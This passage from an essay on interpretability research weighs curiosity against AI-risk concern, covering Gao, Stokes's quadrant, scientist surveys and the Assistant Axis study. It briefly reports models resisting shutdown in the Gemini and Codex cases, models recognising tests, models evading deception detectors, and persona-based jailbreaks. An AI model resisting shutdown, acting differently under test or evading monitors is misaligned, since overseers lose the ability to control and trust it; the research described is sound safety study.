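This does not justify studying whatever seems interesting. Ngo explicitly rejects "trying to scientifically understand deep learning" as too broad a standard, because he expects most research on training methods to help people design better training methods and little else. He is judging a whole kind of research by its expected effects, and the DeepMind team also judges individual projects this way. Much of the disagreement about theories of change is therefore about when to stop asking for one. Ngo would stop once he has chosen a kind of science, whereas the DeepMind team would ask again every few weeks.

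A reviewer of the essay noticed that the grid leaves out research that examines a model's internals but is still superficial, such as finding that adjusting a parameter improves performance without learning why. The reviewer would ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism. By that standard, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly superficial, even though it worked directly on the model's activations.

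### Gao's reasons for seeking full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended ambitious reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published the same month as the DeepMind team's announcement. Gao wrote in a personal capacity. He argued mainly on safety grounds and said little about the beauty of the subject.

One of Gao's reasons is that a mechanistic explanation helps when several accounts of a model fit its behaviour equally well, as they might if the model were scheming. Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can make the program print messages as it runs and guess from them what went wrong, but this takes many attempts because each message contains little information. With a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state, the programmer may discover several false assumptions at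 once.

The other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it. One who doesn't is like someone who fixes software by switching settings until the problem goes away, with no idea when it might come back. The DeepMind team, however, expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if AGI arrives soon. If AGI arrives later and looks different, people will struggle to guess which discoveries will carry over, and much existing work in mechanistic interpretability already carries over poorly.

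A commenter under Gao's post added an argument about deception. If developers use a detector to train a model or to choose between models, they reward models that evade it. They can slow this down, but it still limits how useful the detector can be. Developers who understood the underlying fault could correct it directly, and the commenter thought their methods might also be harder to evade.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that researchers need measurable progress, and thinks ambitious work can provide it. One test replaces a feature's real activations with the ones a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. The strictest tests Gao knows of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually tighten them.

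Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out the layers that contain the model's neurons. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test such a circuit, the team replaced everything outside it with average activations from the whole range of training text, and the model could still do the task. Using averages only from examples of the task would have made the test easier, because those averages could carry information about the task into the rest of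 the network.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because the team trained new models that were designed to be interpretable. Neurons picked at random from those models are also much harder to understand than the ones in the circuits. Gao hopes that researchers can build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. This may be impossible, but Gao thinks research should make big bets.

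Another commenter doubted that the goal makes sense. They argued that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that even one perfectly reliable answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If ambitious researchers settled for strong but incomplete evidence, the commenter couldn't see how they differed from pragmatic ones. But the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. At least in this exchange, the two sides agreed more about what researchers should do than about what to call it.

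### Bohr, Pasteur and Edison

The idea that curiosity and use belong to different kinds of research owes a lot to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military science during the Second World War. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a work on how economists can influence policy, summarises his 1945 report to the US government. Basic research expands knowledge "without thought of practical ends", applied research turns that knowledge into inventions, and development turns those into things people can use. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wanted it strictly separated from practical research, which he saw as a threat to it. Ngo's hope that open-ended science will lead to safety has much in common with Bush's view.

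Critics replied that the division between basic and applied research was flawed and came partly from the politics of government funding. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) adds that the labels let governments favour one kind of research over the other. Governments mainly backed basic research in the decades after the war and applied research from the 1990s, although the boundary had always been fluid.

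Bush had put basic and applied research at different points on one line. In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes instead asked separately whether a piece of research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it.

| | Use does not inspire it | Use inspires it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
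| Does not seek fundamental understanding | No named type | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted to know how atoms are built. Edison wanted an electric lamp that would last and sell, and he could test one filament after another without a theory of why most burned out. Pasteur's work was as practical as Edison's and as fundamental as Bohr's. He studied fermentation and the spoilage that cost brewers and winemakers a great deal of money, and he helped establish that microbes cause both.

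Stokes's table treats understanding and usefulness as separate aims, so a project can pursue both. It doesn't show that projects with both aims do better. "Pasteur's quadrant" is also a flattering label that people like to claim. Klahr (2019) writes in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* that researchers who study learning often cite Stokes to suggest that most of their field's work belongs in that quadrant, or should. Klahr objects that Stokes's own view was broader.

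### A proposal for interpretability

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applies Stokes's scheme to the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious researchers. It compares this dispute to an older one in innovation economics about how to balance basic and applied science so that technology advances fastest. It argues that interpretability researchers should start from practical problems and try to understand them deeply. Basic researchers would then move towards more useful problems, applied researchers would look harder for explanations, and both groups would innovate faster.

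Understanding is supposed to produce less brittle solutions, ones that work beyond the cases somebody tried. Researchers who know why a fix works can apply it to new cases and predict where it should fail. In the tests of Sonnet 4.5, for example, different steering directions gave conflicting results. If an auditor could explain how the model recognises a test and what each direction changes, they could say which result to believe and whether the method should work on the next model.

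The DeepMind team once made a similar prediction, that a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The reasoning was sensible, because a classifier that uses meaningful features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the training examples. But the prediction seems to have been mostly false. A defender of use-inspired basic research can reply that readable features are not the same as an explanation of the behaviour. That is fair, but it means that researchers can wrongly believe they understand something well enough to generalise.

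Other areas of AI offer better precedents. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts lists findings about the insides of networks that led to practical improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus invented a way to trace what an image network responds to and used it to find a classifier that beat the best of its time. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns it has already seen in a text, later led to improvements in a rival design called the state space model. These cases show that understanding can be useful, but not that it is useful for safety. Most of them made AI systems perform better, and Stokes's question about use covers uses of any kind.

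### Placing three projects

Anthropic's early research on superposition looks like Bohr's kind of work. The researchers studied it in toy models, and nobody needed the answer to fix a product. But in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on future goals, Olah (2023) describes the research as an attempt "to create a foundation" for mechanistic interpretability and explains what he hoped people would build on it. If a distant use counts, the research belongs with Pasteur's. Stokes's question about use has no time limit, so a researcher can put almost any project in Pasteur's box by describing uses it might eventually lead to.

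The DeepMind team's work on entity recognition seems to fit Pasteur's box better. Language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar people and things. Using SAEs, the researchers found that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a given person or thing. This finding is about how the model works, and it also bears on a serious practical problem. In retrospect, though, the team thinks the project mattered less for its insights into invented facts than as evidence that SAEs can uncover things nobody was looking for. The practical problem may have prompted the research without being what the research helped most.

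The steering of Sonnet 4.5 resembles Edison's work, since the method was crude and it worked, but nobody explained why. Judged by that result alone, it was applied research, but the way Lindsey's team works might put it in Pasteur's box. According to the DeepMind team's account, which Lindsey helped with, his team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and follows its curiosity, trying things out until it understands what is going on. It often finds a practical task for the insight afterwards. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

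All three placements depend on what the researchers were aiming at and how far ahead they were looking, which readers can't tell from the finished result. The scheme is therefore better for researchers describing their own programme than for sorting papers.

### When the two aims recommend different next steps

The synthesis does affect the choice of topic. Someone who took the ICML paper's advice would probably not spend months on how a model decides where to break a line. They could put the same effort into how a model recognises a test, which is also a question about what a network represents and how it uses the information. The DeepMind team similarly says that studying why a model is deceptive can satisfy people who care about both scientific beauty and safety, but admits that its members might not choose such projects for curiosity alone. Choosing topics this way is a small sacrifice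 for someone who likes many puzzles, but a large one for someone fascinated by one particular question with no foreseeable use.

The synthesis is less helpful for deciding how long to stay with a topic. In the Gemini shutdown case, the DeepMind team stopped once the model complied with a clearer prompt. That was a good place to stop for a team that needed to know whether Gemini was resisting control. A researcher who wanted to understand the behaviour would also have asked why the model had sometimes put the maths problems first, and why some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted after the same clarification. Both are studying a practical problem and want to understand it, so each can claim to be doing use-inspired basic research, but they disagree about what to do next.

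The same is true of the larger dispute. Gao wants to understand networks fully because of what AGI might do, and the DeepMind team wants to understand particular behaviours for the same reason. Both could be placed in Pasteur's box. They disagree about two things that Stokes's questions don't address: how complete an explanation has to be before it protects anyone, and whether there is time to get it.

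In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that combining understanding and usefulness is unstable. He imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and another for whether they improve a chosen measure, such as deception detection. Improvements on the second are easier to see, so they come to determine which projects survive. Researchers then do the extra work of looking inside the model, compete against simpler methods that don't require it, and have no freedom to pursue understanding for its own sake. This is close to Bush's old fear that practical research drives out pure research.

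yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the sentence, and the translator may describe thoughts the model never had. He concluded in May 2026 that the tools fail as explanations and might also fail as safety measures. Anthropic later used such tools in its production monitors, which suggests he was too pessimistic about their usefulness. His point about explanation still stands, because a monitor can be useful without explaining the mechanism.

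It is less clear whether one aim must displace the other. A proxy task can itself measure understanding, since the DeepMind team accepts a tested prediction as a proxy task. Lindsey's team, which the DeepMind team considers unusually successful, has also stayed curious while producing practical results. But the DeepMind team expects that approach to suit few other researchers, and one well-equipped group's success is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

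Interpretability researchers have not settled on a common programme either. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed an ICML workshop to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, after an earlier edition drew more than 600 people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that how to divide resources between the field's research directions is an open, non-technical problem. For a single project, the ICML paper's emphasis on knowing where a solution works suggests a partial answer. Researchers can often stop at a fix that works if they can easily repeat a test on every new model. But if they must trust the fix in a situation they can't test beforehand, such as a model capable enough to hide its aims, they have a practical reason to keep asking why it works.

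## Whether curiosity and risk concern can be told apart in real researchers

Two researchers who keep asking why a fix works might look the same to an observer, even if one worries that a future AI system could hide its aims and the other just wants to answer an open question. "Curiosity-driven" and "risk-motivated" could describe two groups of people, or two motives that most researchers in the field have in different proportions. Researchers' own accounts mostly support the second reading, but those accounts come from a few prominent people.

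### Two questions

One way to separate the motives is to imagine that one of them no longer applies, and to ask what the person would do:

1. Would they stay if the work proved useless for safety?
2. Would they stay if AI risk proved negligible?

In the first case, AI is still dangerous, but this particular research can't help. In the second, there is no danger to prevent. Together, the answers give four types.

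| Stays if the work is useless for safety | Stays if AI risk is negligible | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Curiosity is enough on its own |
| No | No | The person needs the work to reduce a real risk |
| No | Yes | The person has both motives, and risk concern comes first |
| Yes | No | The danger is what makes the subject interesting |

The third type is consistent. Someone might love interpretability and also believe that people who can help prevent a catastrophe ought to do so. If her work can't help, she feels obliged to find work that can. If the danger disappears, so does the obligation, and she can stay because she enjoys the work. The fourth type is probably rarer, and resembles a volcanologist who can't stop eruptions but would lose interest in a volcano that had gone extinct.

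The answers show which motive decides whether a person stays, but the other motive may still be strong. Someone who stays out of curiosity may also worry a great deal about AI, and someone who stays out of concern about risk may enjoy the work every day. People also stay in jobs for the salary, their colleagues or out of habit, so a fair version of the questions would assume equally good conditions elsewhere.

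Enjoyment complicates the test further because it affects how much people get done. Suppose an interpretability researcher gets 1.5 times as much done as she would in AI control, which tries to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI can do, because she finds interpretability more exciting. Suppose also that the same amount of work reduces risk 1.3 times as much in control. An hour of her time then reduces risk by 1.5 units in interpretability and 1.3 in control, so she should stay in interpretability even if she cares only about risk. A colleague who cared only about the beauty of the problems would also stay, so staying is weak evidence of either motive.

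### What researchers say about their reasons

Chris Olah is motivated by both curiosity and concern about risk, though someone who had read only *Zoom In* might assume that curiosity was his whole motive. In 2019, when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI, he wrote in an online discussion that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had spent almost seven years obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks, and he found even the partial answers beautiful.

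The optimism in question was about whether researchers could ever fully understand neural networks, so Olah's remark doesn't rank beauty above safety. By then he had also thought through several ways interpretability might reduce risk, such as checking a system for faults before its release. His remark suggests that he would stay if AI risk proved negligible, but it doesn't show what he would do if the risk were real and his work couldn't reduce it.

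Neel Nanda has discussed both motives more openly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, held on 17 and 21 July 2025, he said that he finds the problems of mechanistic interpretability "very pretty" and that short feedback loops, in which an experiment quickly shows whether an idea works, motivate him. He thought he would be much less effective in another field, even leaving aside what he had learned in this one. In the second part of the interview, he said he was "very concerned about AGI safety". In an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said it would be "so embarrassing" if AGI killed everyone and people could have interpreted it but hadn't tried hard enough.

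His career advice also involves both motives. He expects interpretability to attract more than its share of safety researchers, partly because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe" and partly because it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. So he thinks someone who is "kind of indifferent" between areas should probably choose a more neglected one. But he also thinks people in AI safety overestimate how easily researchers can switch areas, and that some people do their best work only on problems that excite them.

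Nanda seems closest to the third type. He changed what he worked on when he stopped expecting complete reverse-engineering to provide strong guarantees of safety, even though his earlier research had included what he calls an "unexpectedly beautiful algorithm" for modular addition. This change is better evidence than a statement about motives, because he had to give something up. It is still ambiguous, since a research programme that is making disappointing progress may also become less enjoyable.

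One of Nanda's beliefs makes the first question hard to apply to him. He is most convinced by the simple argument that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing, and he would be surprised if real, practically relevant understanding contributed nothing. Someone who believes this will rarely have to choose between curiosity and safety, because they will see almost any real insight as useful. The belief may be true, but it is also convenient for someone who loves understanding things, and neither Nanda nor anyone else can easily tell how much he believes it because it is convenient.

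The DeepMind team that Nanda leads has described the same difficulty in its own past. When it pursued ambitious reverse-engineering, it hoped the work would eventually help AGI go well, but its "main focus in practice" was general, deep understanding. An observer of the team's daily work in those years would have had trouble telling it apart from a group of pure scientists.

In its December 2025 post, the team also responds to readers who say they care about both scientific beauty and making AGI go well. The team calls this "very reasonable" and the two "actually pretty compatible", since people often get much more done when they find their work satisfying. But curiosity alone might have led the team's members to other projects. Concern about risk seems to rule out many of the puzzles they could work on, and curiosity seems to help them choose among the rest.

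Conversely, a researcher can choose questions out of curiosity and become concerned about the effects afterwards. A commenter under the post wrote that open-ended curiosity had generally driven their own work, and then judged the results by their consequences. They thought their curiosity had perhaps been more in line with what is good than most people's, through luck or some skill they didn't understand, but they suspected that some of their interests, such as early cryptocurrency, had done more harm than good.

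Concern can also create curiosity. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo wrote that failures of strategy in AI safety had inspired much of his research on coalitional agency, a theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents. He also wrote that good strategy requires "deep curiosity" about how strategy works. Without the concern, he would not have had the question he became curious about, so there may be no answer to whether curiosity or concern really motivates him.

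None of these people rejects the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The nearest case is Daniel Murfet, because scaling laws made him curious before he began to worry about AI. His interest didn't depend on the risk at that point, but his answers to the two questions may have changed since then. The test can therefore classify a person only at a particular time. Laboratories can also be mixed. David Bau's does pure science alongside work on lie detection and human empowerment.

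### Surveys of other scientists

Surveys can reach people who never give interviews. Two studies of scientists in general help show how motives combine, but neither covered interpretability or alignment researchers, so they can't show how common the four types are in this field.

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, used data on 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development for companies in the United States. All of them had answered a government survey in both 2001 and 2003, which had a response rate of about 80% each year. Respondents rated how important seven factors were to them in a job, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important).

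| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 |
| Independence | 3.56 |
| Salary | 3.49 |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 |
| Job security | 3.40 |
| Level of responsibility | 3.35 |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 |

Scientists rated intellectual challenge highest and contribution to society lowest, but the average ratings were all high, and the highest and lowest were only half a point apart. Scientists who cared more about challenge also tended to care more about contributing to society. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, so either rating accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Still, if the motives belonged to two opposed groups, the correlation should have been negative.

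Some people give high ratings to everything, which could produce a positive correlation by itself. That probably isn't the main explanation, because the importance of salary had almost no correlation with either challenge or contribution to society (0.01 in both cases). A more worrying explanation is that some people may give high ratings to whatever sounds admirable, since wanting a challenge and wanting to help society both sound better than wanting money.

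Sauermann and Cohen also compared the 2001 ratings with the number of patent applications each person reported in 2003 for the previous five years. They combined challenge and independence into one measure and adjusted for factors such as field, experience and type of employer. People who scored 0.45 points higher on this measure, a typical difference between respondents, reported 19% more patent applications. A typical difference in how important people rated salary was associated with about 16% more. Wanting to contribute to society was not significantly related to patent applications.

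Longer hours didn't explain the advantage of people who wanted a challenge. Those who worked longer applied for more patents, up to about 59 hours a week, but controlling for hours barely changed the results for motives. Sauermann and Cohen suspect that motives affect which problems people choose and how they think about them, though they couldn't measure this directly.

This is some evidence that people who like hard problems produce more, which supports the DeepMind team's remark about productivity. It doesn't show that they produce more of what matters for safety. Patent counts include trivial and harmful inventions, so they can't show whether the scientists who wanted to help society helped it more. The results are also only associations, and people who enjoy a challenge may end up in jobs with more chances to invent.

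In *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization*, a working paper that became a 2011 article in *Research Policy*, Lam (2010) studied a narrower decision, asking why academics patent their discoveries or start companies. Lam sorted the possible rewards into "gold" (money), "ribbon" (reputation and career) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of the work itself). The evidence came from 36 interviews and an online survey of scientists at five British research universities, with about 735 responses (24% of those contacted). Respondents who had worked with industry rated eight possible reasons from "not relevant" to "very important".

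Money for research ranked highest and personal income lowest. Lam also asked the scientists which statement best described their attitude to business. Of those involved in commercial work, 47% were "hybrids", the largest group, who were firmly committed to academic science and saw commercial work as a legitimate part of it. Curiosity was significantly more important to the hybrids than to scientists who wanted universities and business to remain distinct. In interviews, many hybrids also said they wanted their knowledge to do some good. One professor who had founded companies said that academics had "a responsibility" to the nation, since the state and charities paid for their work.

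The interviews also show that an action reveals little about its motive. Other scientists had started companies for quite different reasons. One said his group had been "desperate to get funding" to test its ideas, while another insisted that the purpose of a company was to make money.

Lam's results don't transfer directly to AI safety. The scientists were explaining why they commercialised research, not how they chose what to study, and wanting to see knowledge applied is a different motive from fearing a catastrophe. People with commercial experience may also have been more likely to respond. Lam's method is still relevant, because it let people choose a second statement as well as a first, and the second was usually the neighbouring position on the scale from traditional to entrepreneurial. A survey that made researchers call themselves either curious or worried would divide them into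 two groups even if no such division existed.

### Reasons that suit the audience

People tend to give reasons their listeners respect, a tendency called social desirability bias. Sauermann and Cohen warn that it may affect their averages, but they are less worried about their results on patents. Challenge and contribution to society seem about equally admirable as motives, yet they had very different relationships with patenting, which would be surprising if flattering answers had produced the pattern.

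The survey they used also had an advantage over most interviews, because it asked people what they valued in a job rather than why they had done something. People who have to explain a choice have more reason to make it look good. Lam's survey asked for such explanations, so it was more vulnerable to this bias, as is almost every conversation in which someone asks interpretability researchers why they do their work.

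Scientists can also describe their work differently depending on what they need. Lam cites the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who wrote in 1983 that scientists clearly distinguished basic from applied research when they wanted to protect their independence, and blurred the distinction when they wanted money and public support. An interpretability researcher can present the same project as safety work to one funder and as basic science to another.

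Nanda seemed aware of the problem when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, many of whose listeners want careers that do as much good as possible. He said some of them might suspect him of wanting to build up his own field and of "just saying what I think I can get away with", and replied that he sometimes advises people to work on something else. His admission that the field is a nerd snipe is more informative than his statement that safety matters, which this audience already wanted to hear. Olah's remark about aesthetics likewise deserves a little extra weight because he made it to people who cared about alignment, but only a little, because such audiences also admire candour and good scientific taste.

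Even honest people can misjudge their own motives. Sauermann and Cohen point out that an inventor who earns little from an invention may decide afterwards that money never mattered, and that success may give someone a stronger taste for challenge. To check for this, they compared answers over two years. They found that 77% of respondents gave intellectual challenge the same rating, and that changes in the rating had no relationship with patent output. Motives in that group were fairly stable, but two years is a short time, and everyone in the group already had a doctorate and a job, so the check can't show how they came to like their subjects.

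Researchers' choices when the two motives conflict should be better evidence than what they say, but those choices also need interpretation. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda had supervised, moved to AI control at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nanda thought this was great. The move fits someone who puts risk first, but a good job offer or a preference for the new problems would explain it equally well.

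Staying with a line of research is just as ambiguous a sign of motive. When the DeepMind team gave up on complete explanations of networks, Leo Gao of OpenAI kept pursuing them, but Gao believes they will help make AI safe, so this doesn't show that Gao would continue if the work proved useless. To find researchers who would, an interviewer would need to look among those who share the DeepMind team's pessimism about ambitious reverse-engineering but still do it.

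## Whether curiosity leads researchers to different problems

Researchers' motives may also show in what they choose to study. Someone led by curiosity should prefer general questions about meaning and thought, and small, clean or surprising systems, which are the most likely to yield a complete answer. Someone led by concern about risk should prefer to study behaviour such as deception, and the most capable models, because the first dangerous systems will probably resemble them.

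People on both sides of the debate over curiosity expect it to affect which problems researchers choose. The DeepMind team warns that curious researchers easily get stuck on "interesting but unimportant problems". Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* urges researchers busy with practical work to keep asking what thinking and belief are, which suggests he thinks they might stop.

### Two lists of problems

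Bau cites four papers under the scientific view, and the DeepMind team lists settings where it thinks exploration is likely to be useful. The table compares what the two documents cover.

| Subject | Bau's essay | DeepMind team's post |
|---|---|---|
| How models represent facts, functions, conditions and word meanings | Scientific view | Not on the list |
| Whether models have beliefs, goals or intentions | Among the closing questions of the scientific view | Recommended, as "model psychology" |
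| Deception | Adversarial view | Recommended, especially in deployed models |
| Finding a goal hidden in a model | Adversarial view | An example of a good proxy task |
| How reasoning models compute, and what fine-tuning changes | Not mentioned | Recommended |

The top and bottom rows fit the prediction, but the second row shows an overlap. A philosopher could ask out of pure interest whether a model has goals, while the DeepMind team wants to know because the answer affects whether the model is safe. The two documents were written for different purposes, so comparing them can't show what curious or worried researchers choose in general.

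Two of Bau's four papers are examples of the scientific view in practice. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked how a language model picks out list items that meet a condition. They studied the model's attention heads, which give weight to earlier words by comparing a set of numbers at the current word, called the query, with another set at each earlier word. When Llama-70B had to find the fruit in a list, certain heads gave high weight to the fruit. The researchers saved those queries and inserted them while the model was searching a different list for a vehicle.

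The model now chose the fruit in the second list about 86% of the time in tests of this kind, so the queries encoded something like the condition "is this a fruit?". The same heads worked almost as well for professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%) and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). The transplant also failed when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seemed to mark each item as a match or not while reading it, which made a later search less necessary.

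In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues studied how models with about seven or eight billion weights copy text. Some attention heads copy it fragment by fragment, and others copy whole words by their meaning. When the researchers disabled 32 of the fragment-copying heads, one model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly. They compare this to a patient with a brain injury who read the word CANARY as "parrot". Disabling the meaning-copying heads made the model worse at translation, but it could still copy nonsense.

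Both papers address general questions about meaning, as predicted for a curious laboratory. But neither relies on a toy model, and Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose using their result to detect concepts without training a probe.

### Who studies small systems

The DeepMind team's list of good settings leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. The team says it still likes model organisms built to show one specific property, and its own example of a proxy task involves a model that researchers gave a hidden goal. It is less enthusiastic about attempts to build an all-purpose imitation of a misaligned future model.

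Leaving small systems off the list would not separate the two motives neatly, because people concerned about risk study them too. ARC studies networks with as few as eight parameters because of risk, and Gao's team trains small, unusually readable models for the same reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes ambitious interpretability as a programme that supporters justify on safety grounds but whose results still come mainly from controlled, small-scale settings. Conversely, Gurnee and colleagues spent months studying how a commercial model breaks lines, a question with no obvious bearing on catastrophe.

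The size of the system a researcher studies seems to depend more on how complete an explanation they want than on why they want it. Anyone who insists on a full explanation has to start with a small system, whether they want it for its beauty or for a safety guarantee. Similarly, in alignment theory, Garrabrant says the problems stayed mostly the same when MIRI's researchers began presenting their work as a puzzle instead of a safety agenda.

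### "What is the Assistant?"

Lindsey's team at Anthropic fits the prediction worst. It tends to follow its curiosity first and look for practical tasks later. One might expect it to start from a list of dangerous behaviours instead, because it is small (five members when the DeepMind team described it) and helps audit new models for safety.

One project, led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that developers train a chatbot to play. According to the DeepMind team, the group explored without a clear goal for a month or two, well beyond the two weeks that the DeepMind team aims for. The group then noticed that the main difference between the characters a model can play seemed to be how much they resembled the Assistant. It settled on a practical test only after that, checking whether holding a model close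 to the Assistant would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues published the result in *The Assistant Axis* in January 2026. They used three models that anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle or a hive, and had it answer 240 questions in each role with several versions of the instructions.
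2. They averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role, which gave a point for each character.
3. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most.

In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to consultants and reviewers. The model's ordinary Assistant behaviour lay very close to the consultants' end, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis more directly, as the average activations of the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the roles.

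Steering the models away from the Assistant changed the identities they gave in their answers. When Qwen was asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, the answer became that it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Models also drifted along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations about coding they stayed near the Assistant, but they moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model was from the Assistant after one exchange, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role mattered as well, since a model playing an angel did less harm than one playing a demon at about the same distance from the Assistant.

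To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, on how far the activations h must point along the axis v:

new h = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, assuming v has length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. The method therefore doesn't change a model while it is behaving like the Assistant.

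In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, with no loss of overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best, so the figure may somewhat overstate the effect. Still, a question that would fit Bau's scientific list led to a plausible safety measure.

The DeepMind team attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to its taste in problems and partly to its early access to new frontier models and their training records, where there is a lot left to discover. Access can't be the whole explanation, because the published experiments used public models. The DeepMind team also suspects the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with proxy tasks.

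The researchers' own experience with records from the training of Gemini 3 Pro was different. They found the work much less productive until they had a goal, even a tentative one. One such goal was to find strange behaviour, and they found some, including a model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading". A curious researcher might easily have set the same goal. Both accounts are case studies that insiders told afterwards, and they don't include the explorations that came to nothing.

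### Counts of researchers and papers

Estimates of how many people work on each topic might show which problems the field prefers. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives these figures for 2025:

| Topic | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 44 | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 11 | 50–100 |
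| Detecting lies and deception | 11 | 10–50 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

These numbers seem to support the DeepMind team's impression that most of the field favours basic science, but they are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* says that its compilers aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" have the same estimate, and their lists of names begin the same way, so the compilers may not have estimated the two separately.

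The topics don't correspond to motives either. The review's *Reverse engineering* page justifies the whole topic as a way to predict and safely modify AI systems. The researchers it lists include Bau, Olah and Gao, and the outputs it lists include both papers from Bau's laboratory on list-processing and copying, as well as work on agents that audit models for alignment. The 100 to 200 researchers could all be motivated by curiosity, all by worry about risk, or by any mixture of the two.

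Another count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The organisations it classifies under interpretability have about 120 people in total, including 40 at Anthropic and 12 in Bau's group. It describes the figures for each organisation as intuitive guesses and assigns each organisation to a single category. It includes Bau's group as an AI safety organisation, even though Bau defends research with no practical purpose.

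The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines its six research orientations by goals, assumptions and trade-offs, so they are no better as a measure of motive. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious orientations, it describes research on how abilities develop during training, on predicting and controlling that development, on getting models to explain themselves, and on automating the analysis. The research on how abilities develop comes closest to pure science, since its main aim is a rigorous explanation of how models learn. But people might want that explanation for safety reasons, and the survey says that researchers can combine orientations.

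An older study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), looked beyond the AI safety community. It analysed 185,384 papers connected by citations to two leading conferences on language processing between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in that field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. It defined interpretability broadly, as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems. The number of such papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023.

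Researchers in other areas have used interpretability work. Among survey respondents outside the field, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. More than a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on the most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field showed no strong influence from interpretability work.

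The most common reason respondents gave for valuing the work was to understand what models can and can't do (90%), followed by explaining models to users (66%) and making them more trustworthy (59%). They thought it especially important for research on bias and reasoning. Several also objected to judging it by its usefulness at all, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

This is direct evidence that some people value interpretability for its own sake, though it doesn't show how many do, or whether they study different problems from their colleagues. The respondents volunteered, about 41% were doctoral students, and the field has changed a great deal since.

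### The cost of changing topics

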